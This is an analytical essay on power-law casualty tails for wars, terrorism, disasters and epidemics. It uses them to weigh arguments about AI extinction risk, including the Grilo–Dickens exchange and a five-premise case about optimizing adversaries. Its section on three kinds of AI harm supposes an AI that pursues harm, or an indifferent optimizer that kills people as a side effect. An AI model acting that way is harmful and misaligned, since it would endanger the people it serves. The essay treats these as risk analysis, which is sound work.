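# Optimizing adversaries and the casualty record: whether deliberate harm, by people or by AI, follows historical tails

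## The argument that an optimizer's harm does not follow the historical curve

Historians, seismologists and epidemiologists record the deaths from wars, attacks, earthquakes and epidemics. Most of these events kill few people, and the casualty tail is the part of the record that covers the largest and rarest ones. Some forecasters extend the tail beyond anything on record to estimate how likely a war or an epidemic is to kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it. A few have applied the same method to artificial intelligence.

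Critics of that last step object that the method suits causes of harm that do not make choices, such as earthquakes. They argue that an agent that selects its actions to reach a goal does not draw its results at random from the possible outcomes, so a curve of past results is no guide to what it will do. Whether they are right depends partly on some simple mathematics and partly on why human killers have not killed more people so far.

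### Power laws and their two exponents

The usual description of a casualty tail is a power law. If S is the number of deaths in an event, the chance that S exceeds some size s is

P(S > s) = k s^(−a)

where k fixes how common such events are overall and a is the tail exponent. For comparing sizes only a matters: events at least ten times as deadly are 10^a times rarer. The smaller a is, the more common very large events are. Adult heights do not behave like this, since even the tallest person on record is less than twice the average, and a bell curve describes them well. A power law gives a heavy tail, in which very large events are far more common than under a bell curve. When a is 1 or less the mean is infinite unless something cuts the curve off. In practice this means that the average toll keeps jumping as the record grows longer, because the single largest event dominates the sum.

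Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that catastrophes with a death rate of 1% happened about twice a century, and those with a death rate of 10% about once in five centuries. Ten times the deaths goes with a tenth of the frequency, which is a tail exponent of 1. This rule fails for smaller catastrophes. At a death rate of 0.1% it would give 20 a century, but Steinhardt counted 8. Extending the rule by another factor of ten, to the death of everyone, gives once in 5,000 years, but that number is pure extrapolation because there are no observations at that end.

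Many papers report the exponent of the density, which is roughly the chance of an event of about size s, rather than the exponent of the chance of exceeding s. The density falls as s^−(a+1). Its exponent is larger by one because a band of sizes ten times further up (10,000 to 20,000 dead, say, instead of 1,000 to 2,000) is also ten times wider. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses α for the density exponent and integrates to get the tail, whose exponent is α − 1. Later work on war sizes uses the paper's fitting methods.

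Clauset (2019) found in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 for the 51 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 that killed at least 7,061 people in battle. The tail exponent is one less, 0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are 3.4 times rarer. Mistaking 1.53 for the tail exponent would make them 34 times rarer, and the error would grow by another factor of ten with each further tenfold increase in deaths.

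### Grilo's calculation and Dickens's reply

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens, who both write about the risk of global catastrophe, argued over the use of such a curve for AI in an online exchange. Dickens had offered some off-the-cuff guesses: a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction, and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two and got a 6% chance that AI kills everyone within the decade. He then asked what this would entail for smaller catastrophes. Taking 1.60 as the exponent for battle deaths in war, he reckoned that a catastrophe of a given size has a chance of 0.1^1.60, or about 2.5%, of becoming ten times as large. If only one in forty of the catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone, and killing everyone is 6% likely, then the chance of losing at least a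 tenth must be

0.06 / 0.1^1.60 = 2.39

or 239%. No probability exceeds 100%. Grilo took this as a sign that Dickens's estimate did not fit what is known about catastrophes, and put his own estimate of human extinction over the same ten years below one in a million.

Dickens liked the model as a way of thinking but denied that it applied. In the scenario Dickens found most likely, a superintelligent AI kills everyone or no one, and such outcomes do not follow a power law. Power laws often fit mixtures of different kinds of events fairly well, such as mass deaths from all causes, but Dickens saw little reason to expect one here. AI might kill about a tenth of humanity if, for example, a country gave an autonomous system control of its nuclear arsenal and the system bombed several cities. Dickens put the chance of all such intermediate catastrophes at about one in a thousand over ten years,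 far below the 6% for extinction.

Grilo also extrapolated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100, using forecasts of small AI catastrophes on the prediction site Metaculus. Dickens answered that even someone 99% confident in that power-law model should get most of their estimate from the other 1%. For example, if that 1% goes to a view on which extinction is 30% likely, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, which is 75 times Grilo's figure. A power law can hold the estimate to a few thousandths of a percent only for someone nearly certain that it is the right model for AI, which was the question in dispute.

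### Which exponent 1.60 is

The exponent of 1.60 comes from Clare and Martin (2022). Their paper, *How bad could a war get?*, reviewed six papers and a book that fit power laws to battle deaths per war. The estimates ranged from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. Clare and Martin do not call the number a density exponent, but two of their remarks show that it is one. They note that most empirical power laws have exponents between 2 and 3, which is the usual range that Clauset and colleagues give for density exponents. They also note that an exponent below 2 makes the mean infinite, which is true of density exponents but not of tail exponents, for which the threshold is 1.

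The underlying papers agree. The highest value in the range, 1.74, comes from *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015), which estimated it from wars since 1816 with at least 9,540 battle deaths. The paper's formula for the tail subtracts one from this value, leaving a tail exponent of 0.74. González-Val also regressed each war's rank on its size, an older method that estimates the tail exponent directly, and got a value below 1 every time.

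One can also estimate the tail exponent from the probabilities that Clare and Martin take from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. On Braumoeller's parameters, a given war has a 1 in 200 chance of growing to twice the size of the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The war that kills 8 billion is about 17 times rarer than the other. It is also about 240 times as deadly if one counts 17 million battle deaths for the Second World War, or about 60 times as deadly if one counts 65 million deaths of all kinds. These ratios give a tail exponent of roughly 0.5 or 0.7, respectively. With an exponent of 1.60, the deadlier war would be at least 700 times rarer.

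So 1.60 is a density exponent, and the tail exponent is 0.60. Grilo's calculation becomes 0.06 / 0.1^0.60, or about 24%, which is high but possible, so the contradiction disappears. The same is true across the range of published estimates, which give results from 13% to 33%. Grilo evidently misread the exponent, since *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) correctly defines a "tail index" as the exponent in the probability of exceeding a given size. The choice of record matters, however. For terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues found a density exponent of 2.4, hence a tail exponent of 1.4, which would give a result of about 150%, impossible for a probability.

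The calculation has a smaller flaw whichever exponent is used. A tail exponent describes how the frequency of events changes with their size, so the calculation should scale up the expected number of events, not the probability of at least one. Correcting this barely changes the ten-year figure, which falls from 24% to 22% if catastrophes arrive independently. The correction matters more for Dickens's overall 30% chance of extinction, which simple division turns into an impossible 119% and the corrected calculation turns into 76%.

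Dickens and Grilo still disagree, but no longer because one of them has made an error in probability. On the corrected curve, about three in four catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity leave survivors, compared with about one in sixty on Dickens's guesses. Choosing a different exponent wouldn't settle which is right, because Dickens claims that the curve has the wrong shape.

### Whether real tails fall faster than a power law

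Grilo does not believe in a pure power law either, but he thinks it overstates the chance of extinction rather than understating it. Under a power law, an event that kills at least 8 billion people is exactly as likely to reach 16 billion as one that kills at least 4 billion is to reach 8 billion. Deaths cannot exceed the population, so he expects real tails to bend downwards.

Grilo's 2024 analysis found that the curve of conflict deaths drops abruptly once a year's deaths pass about 0.1% of world population. He took estimates of conflict deaths for each year from 1400 to 2000, as a share of world population, and fitted power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. When the fit included nearly half of all years, the yearly chance of extinction was about 0.012%, which matches the estimate of just under 1% for this century that Clare and Martin discuss. It fell to about 9 in a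 trillion when the fit included only the 32 worst years.

This is real evidence, but it has weaknesses. Counting by year splits the toll of a long war across several data points. The worst year in the series killed just under 1% of humanity, so there is no data for the roughly hundredfold gap between that and extinction. The early figures depend on a correction for missing conflicts that Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, offered as hardly better than a guess. That correction moves the worst years from the two World Wars to the first half of the seventeenth century. The result also depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Grilo fitted 111 families of distribution to the worst tenth of years, the median yearly chance of extinction was zero and the 95th percentile was 5%. He rightly dismissed the 5% figure as absurd, since humanity would hardly have survived six centuries at that rate.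 Clauset and colleagues had warned that curves which fit the observed range equally well can differ enormously beyond it. For wars, they could not rule out the log-normal, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

A finite population explains a bend in the curve near 100%, but not one at 0.1%. If the curve really turns down there, the cause must be something else, such as exhaustion, negotiation, the limited reach of weapons, or the fact that few combatants want to kill everybody. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found this sort of downturn only in civil wars, which tend to de-escalate when they become very large. Wars between states keep a persistent risk of further escalation. A bend that comes from human affairs limits the harm from AI only if the same cause applies to AI.

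### Deaths from machines

An earlier analysis by Grilo put the yearly chance of extinction through war at about 6 in 100 trillion, and a commenter replied with a parody. It argued that machines in traffic and factories have killed only a tiny share of the world's population, so a curve fitted to those deaths would put the chance of extinction by machine at effectively zero, and AI, being a machine, is therefore harmless. The commenter then explained that the mistake is to put advanced AI in the same category as cars and construction equipment, and suggested that people who fear extinction through war are also thinking of a war unlike the earlier ones.

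Grilo agreed that the machine argument fails. He replied that past wars resemble future wars far more closely than car accidents resemble AI, and he thought the record of species extinctions was a better comparison for advanced AI. Another commenter raised asteroids, which have killed almost nobody in the past two centuries, so a curve fitted to those deaths would put the chance of an impact that kills a billion people at almost zero. Grilo replied that the worst year of war in his data was about two and a half orders of magnitude short of extinction, while the worst year of asteroid deaths was at least seven short, so war requires much less extrapolation. This is a fair defence of extrapolating from wars to wars. But the parody still shows that before fitting a curve, somebody has to judge which past events are of the same kind as the future one, a judgement that cannot be made from the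 data.

Grilo's view is more divided than his exchange with Dickens suggests. He accepted elsewhere that a yearly chance as small as his figure for war would make no sense for extinction by AI. But he also holds that only extraordinary evidence would justify giving a conflict fought with AI, biological or nuclear weapons a decent chance of causing extinction. The two positions are consistent if AI used by people as a weapon counts as war and AI acting on its own does not.

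### The objection in five premises

Dickens's reply was brief, and a reader could agree with it without noticing how much it assumes. Stated in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion, numbered here from 1 to 5.

1. Natural harm is a draw from a distribution. An earthquake is an indifferent process, which does not choose where or when to strike, so the past frequency of each size is a reasonable guide to the future.
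2. An optimizing adversary, an agent that chooses its actions with knowledge of the defences to make harm as large as it can, gets a result near the worst it could achieve.
3. The casualty tails of human attackers have the shape they do because of the attackers' limits: what they want, what they can do, and what others do to stop them.
4. A sufficiently capable AI would lack those limits.
5. Therefore the historical casualty tail does not bound the harm that AI could do.

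According to premises 1 and 2, the historical curve and the adversary's result are different quantities. An agent's feasible set is all the outcomes it could bring about with its resources, knowledge and time. The record of past events is a sample from a base distribution, the spread of outcomes that ordinary behaviour produces when nobody selects for harm. An optimizing adversary instead searches its feasible set for the worst outcome. How close it gets depends on how well it can search.

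An obvious objection to this argument is that people also make choices, yet their wars still look like random draws. Clauset could not distinguish the sizes of the larger interstate wars from independent draws from a single fixed power law, or the gaps between outbreaks from a process with the same chance of a new war every year. Under that model, there is a 43% chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years. Braumoeller, in an article from the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, made the stronger claim that only random chance separates a small war from a very large one. If wars planned by generals and presidents still look random, then an agent's ability to choose is not enough to make its harm depart from the historical curve.

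Premise 3 is the reply, and Braumoeller's account of war gives it some support. In that account, leaders who do not want to lose make a series of decisions, each of which seems reasonable and perhaps reversible at the time, and these lead to a catastrophe that none of them intended. To the extent that the two sides optimize, they do so against each other, for victory or survival rather than for deaths. On this account, war records are a sample of the base distribution after all, and they contain little evidence of what a single agent bent on killing could do. Terrorist attacks are a harder case for the objection because killing is often their purpose. For these attacks, premise 3 has to rely more on what attackers can do and how defenders respond.

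Premise 4 is a stronger claim than it looks, because the casualty ceiling, the largest number of deaths an event can cause, depends on whichever limit is reached first. An AI without fear, fatigue or scruple would still face a low ceiling if it could not obtain the materials for a weapon, or if defenders could cut it off from them. AI would therefore depart from the historical curve only if it were free of every limit that would cap deaths anywhere near the tolls already on record, not just some or even most human limits.

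The historical record counts against any version of this argument that relies on capability alone and treats motive and defence as details. Between 1823 and 2003 armies went from muskets to thermonuclear missiles, yet the distribution of war sizes did not detectably change, which Clauset calls a profound mystery. Grilo makes a similar point about the improvement of weapons between 1400 and 2000. If capability were the limit that mattered, one would expect so large an increase to have fattened the tail. The test is weak, however. Clauset calculates that, with only 95 wars in the data, the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance, and the record excludes only a dramatic shift. Some of the new capability also went into deterrence.

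The conclusion in step 5 only removes a reason for thinking the risk is small. It gives no reason to think the risk is large, and is compatible with AI never killing anybody. Dickens's view that a superintelligent AI kills everyone or no one is a much stronger claim. It holds only if the ceiling on deaths is the whole population and the AI reaches that ceiling whenever it does any serious harm.

### Three kinds of AI harm

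"AI" in the last two steps can refer to three different situations, and the argument is not equally good for each.

When a person uses AI to attack, that person still picks the target and decides when to stop. AI may supply knowledge and labour that the attacker lacked, and so make more attacks feasible, but it does not change what the attacker wants. Many attackers could do more harm than they do but refrain because more would not serve their aims, and this motivational restraint remains when they have a better tool. The human record is therefore still relevant to this case, with an adjustment for capability whose size is open to dispute. Grilo's demand for extraordinary evidence is most reasonable in this case.

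An AI that itself aimed at harm would be an optimizing adversary in the strict sense, and premise 2 would apply to it without modification. The objection fits this case best, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would have such an aim. That reason would have to come from elsewhere before the argument could yield a probability.

An AI may also pursue some other goal effectively and give no weight to the harm this causes. Such an indifferent optimizer chooses its actions, as an earthquake does not, but it does not choose them to kill people as an attacker does. Premise 2, as worded, is false for it. Its result lies near the best outcome for its own goal, and the number of deaths depends on how that outcome affects people. Perhaps no one dies if it leaves their land, food and air alone, and perhaps everyone dies if it does not. This is close to the everyone-or-no-one pattern Dickens described.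 But that pattern requires a premise that is not among the five, that the best way to reach the AI's goal is incompatible with human survival.

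## Whether deliberate harms have heavier tails than natural disasters

If being able to choose a target makes extreme harm more likely, attacks and wars should have heavier tails than earthquakes and storms. This claim is cruder than the five-premise objection, which concerns agents without human limits, but we can check it against existing records.

*Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) collects tail exponents for deaths from earlier studies of single hazards. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) makes new estimates by applying one method to databases of both wars and disasters. Other papers examine one kind of harm more closely. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyses terrorism since 1968, and *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size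 distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) analyses single attacks and battles within wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers two thousand years of wars. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers epidemics since 429 BC, and *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyses the same data.

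All the figures below are tail exponents for deaths, with deliberate harms first.

| Harm | Period | Cut-off (deaths) | Tail exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1968–2006 | 12 | 1.38 | Clauset and colleagues |
| Terrorist attacks | various | not stated | 1.4 | Hanson |
| Attacks and battles within nine modern wars | various | not stated | about 1.5 | Spagat and colleagues |
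| Wars | various | not stated | 0.41 | Hanson |
| Interstate wars | 1823–2003 | 7,061 | 0.53 | Clauset |
| Wars of all kinds | 1816–2007 | 3,000 | 0.63 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Conflicts (Oslo data) | 1946–2008 | 1,000 | 0.54 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Conflicts (Uppsala data) | 1989–2014 | 1,000 | 0.64 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Wars and mass killings by governments | AD 1–2015 | 25,000 | 0.67 | Cirillo and Taleb |
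| Tornadoes | various | not stated | 1.4 | Hanson |
| Floods | various | not stated | 1.35 | Hanson |
| Hurricanes | various | not stated | 0.58 | Hanson |
| Storms | 1900–2013 | 100 | 0.65 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Earthquakes | various | not stated | 0.41 | Hanson |
| Earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 1,000 | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Wildfires | 1900–2013 | 50 | 0.51 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
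| Miscellaneous accidents | 1900–2013 | 100 | 0.81 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| All disasters | 1900–2013 | 5,000 | 0.48 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| Epidemics | 429 BC–2020 | 200,000 | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics | 429 BC–2020 | 33,100 | 0.34 | Corral |
| Whooping cough and measles | various | not stated | 0.26 | Hanson |

With an exponent of 1.4, a terrorist attack ten times as deadly is about 1/25 as likely (0.1^1.4 = 0.04), while an earthquake ten times as deadly, with an exponent of 0.41, is about 2/5 as likely (0.1^0.41 = 0.39). Attacks and earthquakes a hundred times as deadly are about 1/630 and 1/7 as likely, respectively.

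The difference also appears in the share of deaths caused by the single worst event. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 accounts for about 7% of the deaths in the terrorism data. The Second World War accounts for about 41% of the deaths in the 662 wars that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti used, and the Black Death for about 39% of the deaths in the 72 recorded epidemics.

Deliberate harms do not have consistently heavier or lighter tails than natural disasters. Terrorism has about the same exponent as floods and tornadoes, and wars have about the same exponent as earthquakes. Hanson's compilation gives 0.41 for both wars and earthquakes. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti estimate a heavier tail for earthquakes (0.51) than for wars (0.63), but a different cut-off could remove a gap that small.

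Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Hanson's figure for terrorism is not independent of the first row, because the terrorism study is one of the compilation's sources. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's "all disasters" include industrial and transport accidents as well as natural hazards. Their margin of error for wildfires, ±0.01, is far too narrow. The 146 fires killed 3,665 people, so at most 71 fires can have killed more than 50 each, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.06. They also plotted a Wikipedia list of terrorist attacks since 1910 and found no power-law tail, though this may be due more to the list than to the attacks.

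### The terrorism record and the attacks of 11 September

The exponent of 1.38 comes from a database in which 9,101 attacks killed at least one person, and those attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The power law fits the 547 attacks that killed at least 12. Clauset and colleagues found that its general form held for nearly four decades, through the end of the Cold War and the spread of suicide bombing. They concluded that the largest attacks belong to the same distribution as the ordinary ones.

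The exponent varies a good deal by location and weapon, however. Counting the injured along with the dead, it was 1.02 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD and 1.51 elsewhere. It was 1.6 for knives, 1.52 for explosives, 1.37 for firearms and 0.9 for fire. For chemical and biological weapons it was only 0.5, about as low as for wars. That last figure is based on just 19 attacks, and the database overstates the casualties of the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo. Still, one would expect this pattern if ordinary weapons helped keep the terrorism tail light.

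In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tried to determine whether the September 11 attack in New York was a freak event, making as few assumptions as they could about the distribution of deaths per attack. Their database records 2,749 deaths in that attack and about 500 in the next deadliest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007. Their method has five steps.

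1. Remove the New York attack from the list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, so that it cannot influence the fit.
2. Draw attacks at random from the remaining list, allowing repeats, until there is a new list of the same length.
3. Fit a curve to the tail of the new list.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more. This is 1 − F^n, where F is the chance that one such attack stays below that size and n is the number of attacks in the tail, plus one for the attack removed at the start.
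5. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times and average the results.

The repetition matters because a few large attacks largely determine the fitted curve, and another forty years of the same terrorism could easily have produced a different few. With a power law starting at 10 deaths, a deadly attack had, on average, about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that large was 30%. Letting the starting point of the tail vary raised the estimate to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Two curves that eventually fall faster than a power law gave lower estimates, 19% for a stretched exponential and 11% for a log-normal. The estimates therefore range from 11% to 35%, which is too high for an attack of that size to be a statistical outlier.

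They then forecast the chance of another attack on that scale in 2012–2021. If deadly attacks continued at the 2007 rate of about 2,000 a year, the chance was 19 to 46%. At 400 a year it was 4 to 12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94%. The number of attacks affected the forecast even more than the choice of curve did.

The comparison with natural disasters needs two qualifications. First, the exponent of 1.4 comes from a mixture of attacks, and the international ones, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, have a noticeably heavier tail. They make up 12% of the data and have a tail exponent of only 0.93. On that exponent alone, the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York was about 48%. Second, the database contains only attacks that took place. As Clauset and Woodard point out, the numbers already reflect past prevention, so the exponent measures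 what terrorists achieved while police and intelligence services were trying to stop them.

### Wars, epidemics and the size of the population

Cirillo and Taleb report a shape parameter, ξ, which is the reciprocal of the tail exponent. For wars they found ξ = 1.50, hence an exponent of 0.67. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite mean, which the finite population rules out. Their remedy is to stretch the scale on which they measure deaths. They replace each toll Y with

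Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the population of the world, 7.2 billion in 2015. Tolls far below H hardly move. The Second World War killed about 73 million people on their figures, equivalent to 228 million in the population of 2015, and the formula turns this into 231 million. But half the world's population, 3.6 billion, becomes 5.0 billion, nine tenths becomes 16.6 billion, and the whole population becomes infinity. Since Z has no upper limit, an unbounded heavy-tailed curve can describe it without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fit that curve and then convert back to real deaths.

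The fit to the stretched data, adjusted for population growth, has a tail exponent of 0.63. Its mean for conflicts that kill at least 145,000 people is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The recorded average is too low because the record is too short to contain the largest conflicts that the curve allows. For epidemics that kill at least 200,000 people, the fitted mean is 20.1 million deaths and the recorded average is 13.9 million.

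This treatment keeps the death toll within the population, but it doesn't show that anything would stop a war before it killed everyone. Corral calculated that it changes the death toll of even the Black Death, the largest epidemic on record, by less than 1%, so the observed data cannot confirm or refute the shape of the curve near the limit. The limit also doesn't thin the tail much. With an exponent of 0.63, a conflict that kills at least nine tenths of humanity is about 55% as likely as it would be under the same power law with no limit.

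The data for early centuries are also poor. Historians put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at about 13 million, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth of that. They tested the effect of such errors by drawing each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and the exponent barely changed. This makes sense because an exponent depends on ratios between tolls across several orders of magnitude, and errors in both directions tend to cancel.

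### One attack or a whole war

Among deliberate harms, the exponents differ most between terrorism, at about 1.4, and wars, at about 0.5, but the datasets also define an event differently. The terrorism database counts an attack on one target in one city on one day as an event, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville. A war may include thousands of attacks over many years. When researchers count single attacks and battles within wars, the exponent is close to that of terrorism. Spagat and colleagues cite values clustering around 1.5 for nine modern wars, and *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023) reports about the same for the conflict in Colombia between 1989 and 2018, where the average event killed 6.34 people.

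Adding up many attacks only partly explains why wars have heavy tails. If every war consisted of the same number of attacks, and deaths per attack had a tail exponent of 1.5, total deaths per war would also have an exponent of 1.5, because an exceptionally large total would nearly always be due to one exceptionally large attack. To get an exponent near 0.5, the number of attacks per war must itself have a heavy tail. If that number has an exponent of 0.5, and the size of an attack does not depend on how many there are, the total also has an exponent of 0.5, because a war with a hundred times as many attacks kills about a hundred times as many people.

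So the heavy tail of wars comes mainly from how much the fighting escalates, and single attacks within a war can have a tail as light as that of terrorism. Consistent with this, Clauset and colleagues found that wars become very large because the fighting intensifies, and seldom because they begin with intense fighting or last unusually long. An attacker whose individual attacks have a light tail could therefore still cause enormous harm by carrying out enough of them.

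The boundaries of a war are partly a matter of convention. Cirillo and Taleb note that historians group the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries under one name, although they were many separate conflicts. Splitting any conflict longer than 25 years would reduce the problem, but a 25-year cutoff is as arbitrary as a 17-year one. Grilo counts deaths by year, while Cirillo and Taleb count them by conflict. This helps to explain why Grilo's worst year of conflict since 1400 killed just under 1% of humanity, while the worst conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, the decades-long wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19%.

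Published tables can leave it unclear what counts as one event. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti list 1,957 events in the Oslo conflict data for 1946–2008. Clauset and colleagues extracted 321 conflicts from the same database, totaling 1,833 years of fighting. Each of the 1,957 events is therefore almost certainly one year of a conflict, so a ten-year war appears ten times. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's exponent of 0.54 is still almost the same as Clauset's 0.53 for whole interstate wars, so the choice between counting years of conflict and whole wars may matter less than the choice between counting attacks and wars.

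It is fairer to compare brief events with brief events and long ones with long ones. Earthquakes last for seconds or minutes and have an exponent of 0.41 to 0.51, whereas terrorist attacks and attacks within wars have exponents of about 1.4 to 1.5. Earthquakes therefore have a much heavier tail than these attacks, though tornadoes and floods do not. Wars and epidemics both consist of many smaller events over months or years, and both have exponents roughly between 0.3 and 0.7. Deliberate harm does not clearly have the heavier tail in either comparison.

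*Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) finds tail exponents broadly between 1.0 and 1.5 for conflict and terrorism in Israel and Palestine, but cites a worldwide survey in which exponents ranged from 0.37 to 4.21, so no single exponent describes violent attacks everywhere. For natural hazards, *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) examined 4,055 records of floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. It found signs of heavy tails in the deaths for most years, but it pooled the three hazards, so it cannot show whether floods there still have the light tail that Hanson reported.

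### Missing events and rival curves

An incomplete record can make a tail look heavier than it is. Chroniclers are more likely to have written about an epidemic that killed a million people than one that killed ten thousand. If the smaller ones are missing, the frequency of epidemics seems to fall more slowly as death tolls rise, and the estimated exponent comes out too low. Corral found clear signs that the epidemic data are incomplete. They contain only one epidemic between AD 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two date from before 1813.

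Cirillo and Taleb tested how missing events would affect their results by randomly deleting some of the recorded events and refitting the curve. For wars, the exponent stayed below 1 in more than 99% of trials with up to a tenth of the events removed. But as Corral points out for epidemics, this kind of test cannot correct a bias, because deleting events from a list that already lacks small ones does not restore them. Corral instead restricted the analysis to 1485–2000, when the record is more even, and got an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.34. This agreement does not rule out bias, because the shorter record may be missing small epidemics to a similar degree.

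Before 1998 the terrorism database left out many domestic attacks, and the exponent hovered around 1.0. After 1998 it included them, and the exponent rose to about 1.5. Missing events could similarly explain some of the gap between modern terrorism and ancient wars or plagues. They are unlikely to explain all of it, though, because the exponents are still close to 0.5 for wars since 1823 with more than 7,000 battle deaths and for earthquakes since 1900 with more than 1,000 deaths, and it would be hard to overlook many events of that size.

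It is also unclear whether these tails are power laws. For epidemics, Corral found that a log-normal curve fits all 72 events, while the power law fits only the 43 largest. Simulated log-normal data passed the same graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for a power law. The gap between the two exponents for epidemics, 0.34 and 0.62, is also a reason for caution. Corral's applies from about 33,000 deaths upwards, whereas Cirillo and Taleb's curve bends and gets close to its final exponent only for epidemics that kill several million.

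The evidence on terrorism has shifted as well. The 2007 study rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard, who compared the curves only above 10 deaths, could not tell it from the power law. Spagat and colleagues found that, for attacks within wars and by terrorist groups, power laws fitted to part of the data predicted the rest better than log-normals did. Some newer work does not compare the two. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits only power laws, because a model of how groups of fighters merge and break up predicts them. A good fit supports that model but cannot rule out other models.

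Terrorism has a steeper slope than interstate war, and the difference in event sizes doesn't explain why. The terrorism tolls range from 12 to 2,749, and the war tolls from 7,061 to 16.6 million. If the true curves are log-normal, an exponent is only the slope over the range of sizes studied, and that slope gets steeper as events get larger. Comparing different ranges could therefore distort the result. But if both followed the same log-normal curve, the wars would have the steeper slope, so the two distributions differ.

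Choosing a more flexible curve does not settle how heavy the extreme tail is either. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo recommended replacing the power law with the generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes both power-law tails and tails that stop at a fixed maximum. Cirillo and Taleb fitted this same family to wars since AD 1 and found a very heavy tail, so any thinning of the tail has to come from the data and the unit of counting.

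### Intent and human limits

Terrorism also does less total harm than natural hazards. *Fifty Years of Peril* (2022) compared the two from 1970 to 2019, using databases that cover 99% of the world's population, and found that natural hazards were more than 20 times as harmful. In Asia, where the difference was largest, natural hazards caused the loss of 324 million lifeyears, a unit based on lost years of human life, against 10 million for terrorism. Totals depend on how often events happen as well as how large they get, so this ratio doesn't measure the tail. The gap is also much smaller for war. In Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's data, wars killed 40 million people in 192 years and disasters killed 38 million in 114 years, so disasters killed less than twice as many people per year.

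Intent alone has not produced the heaviest tails. Terrorist attacks, which are often meant to kill, have one of the lightest tails in the table, and the tail for wars is heavy but no heavier than those for earthquakes or epidemics. Anyone who argues that AI would be more dangerous than the historical curve suggests simply because it makes choices has to explain why human choices have not had that effect.

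The reply is again premise 3, that human limits make the tail lighter. The data are compatible with this, since the terrorism exponent already includes the effect of prevention and varies with the weapon and with whether attackers cross a border. But premise 3 would have been compatible with almost any result. Its defenders can cite human limits to explain why deliberate harms do not have heavier tails, but they could have cited intent if the tails had been heavier. A comparison of exponents therefore does not by itself support the premise, which needs evidence about the limits themselves.

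## Harm by chance and harm by choice of target

Attacks and earthquakes differ in so many ways that comparing their exponents cannot isolate the effect of choosing a target. A small invented example can isolate this effect by keeping the sites and defences the same and varying only whether the target is chosen or hit by chance.

For each site, let L be the number of people who would die if it were struck, given the defences in place. An indifferent process hits each site with a probability that does not depend on the defences, so its expected toll is the average of L weighted by those probabilities. An adversary looks at the defences and then picks the site with the largest L. Game theorists call this a best response, the best choice for a player given what the other player has done.

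Suppose a strike would kill 100 people at a stadium, 40 at a railway station, 20 at a market and 10 at each of two offices. An earthquake that is equally likely to hit any of the five sites kills 36 people on average. An attacker who wants as many deaths as possible goes to the stadium and kills 100. Now the city strengthens the stadium so that a strike there would kill only 35. The earthquake's average toll falls to 23, while the attacker moves to the station and kills 40.

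The work on the stadium cut the attacker's toll by 60, but further work there would not lower that toll. Even if the stadium were closed altogether, the attacker would still kill 40 at the station, while the earthquake's expected toll would fall from 23 to 16.

The example also shows how a record of attacks can mislead. If the attacker strikes every year, the record will contain only attacks on the station, each with 40 deaths. An analyst who treated it like an earthquake record would conclude that the stadium was safe and spend everything on protecting the station. Once a strike on the station would kill fewer than 35 people, the attacker would switch to the stadium. How often each site is attacked depends on the defences at the time and is not a fixed property of the site.

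### How to divide a budget

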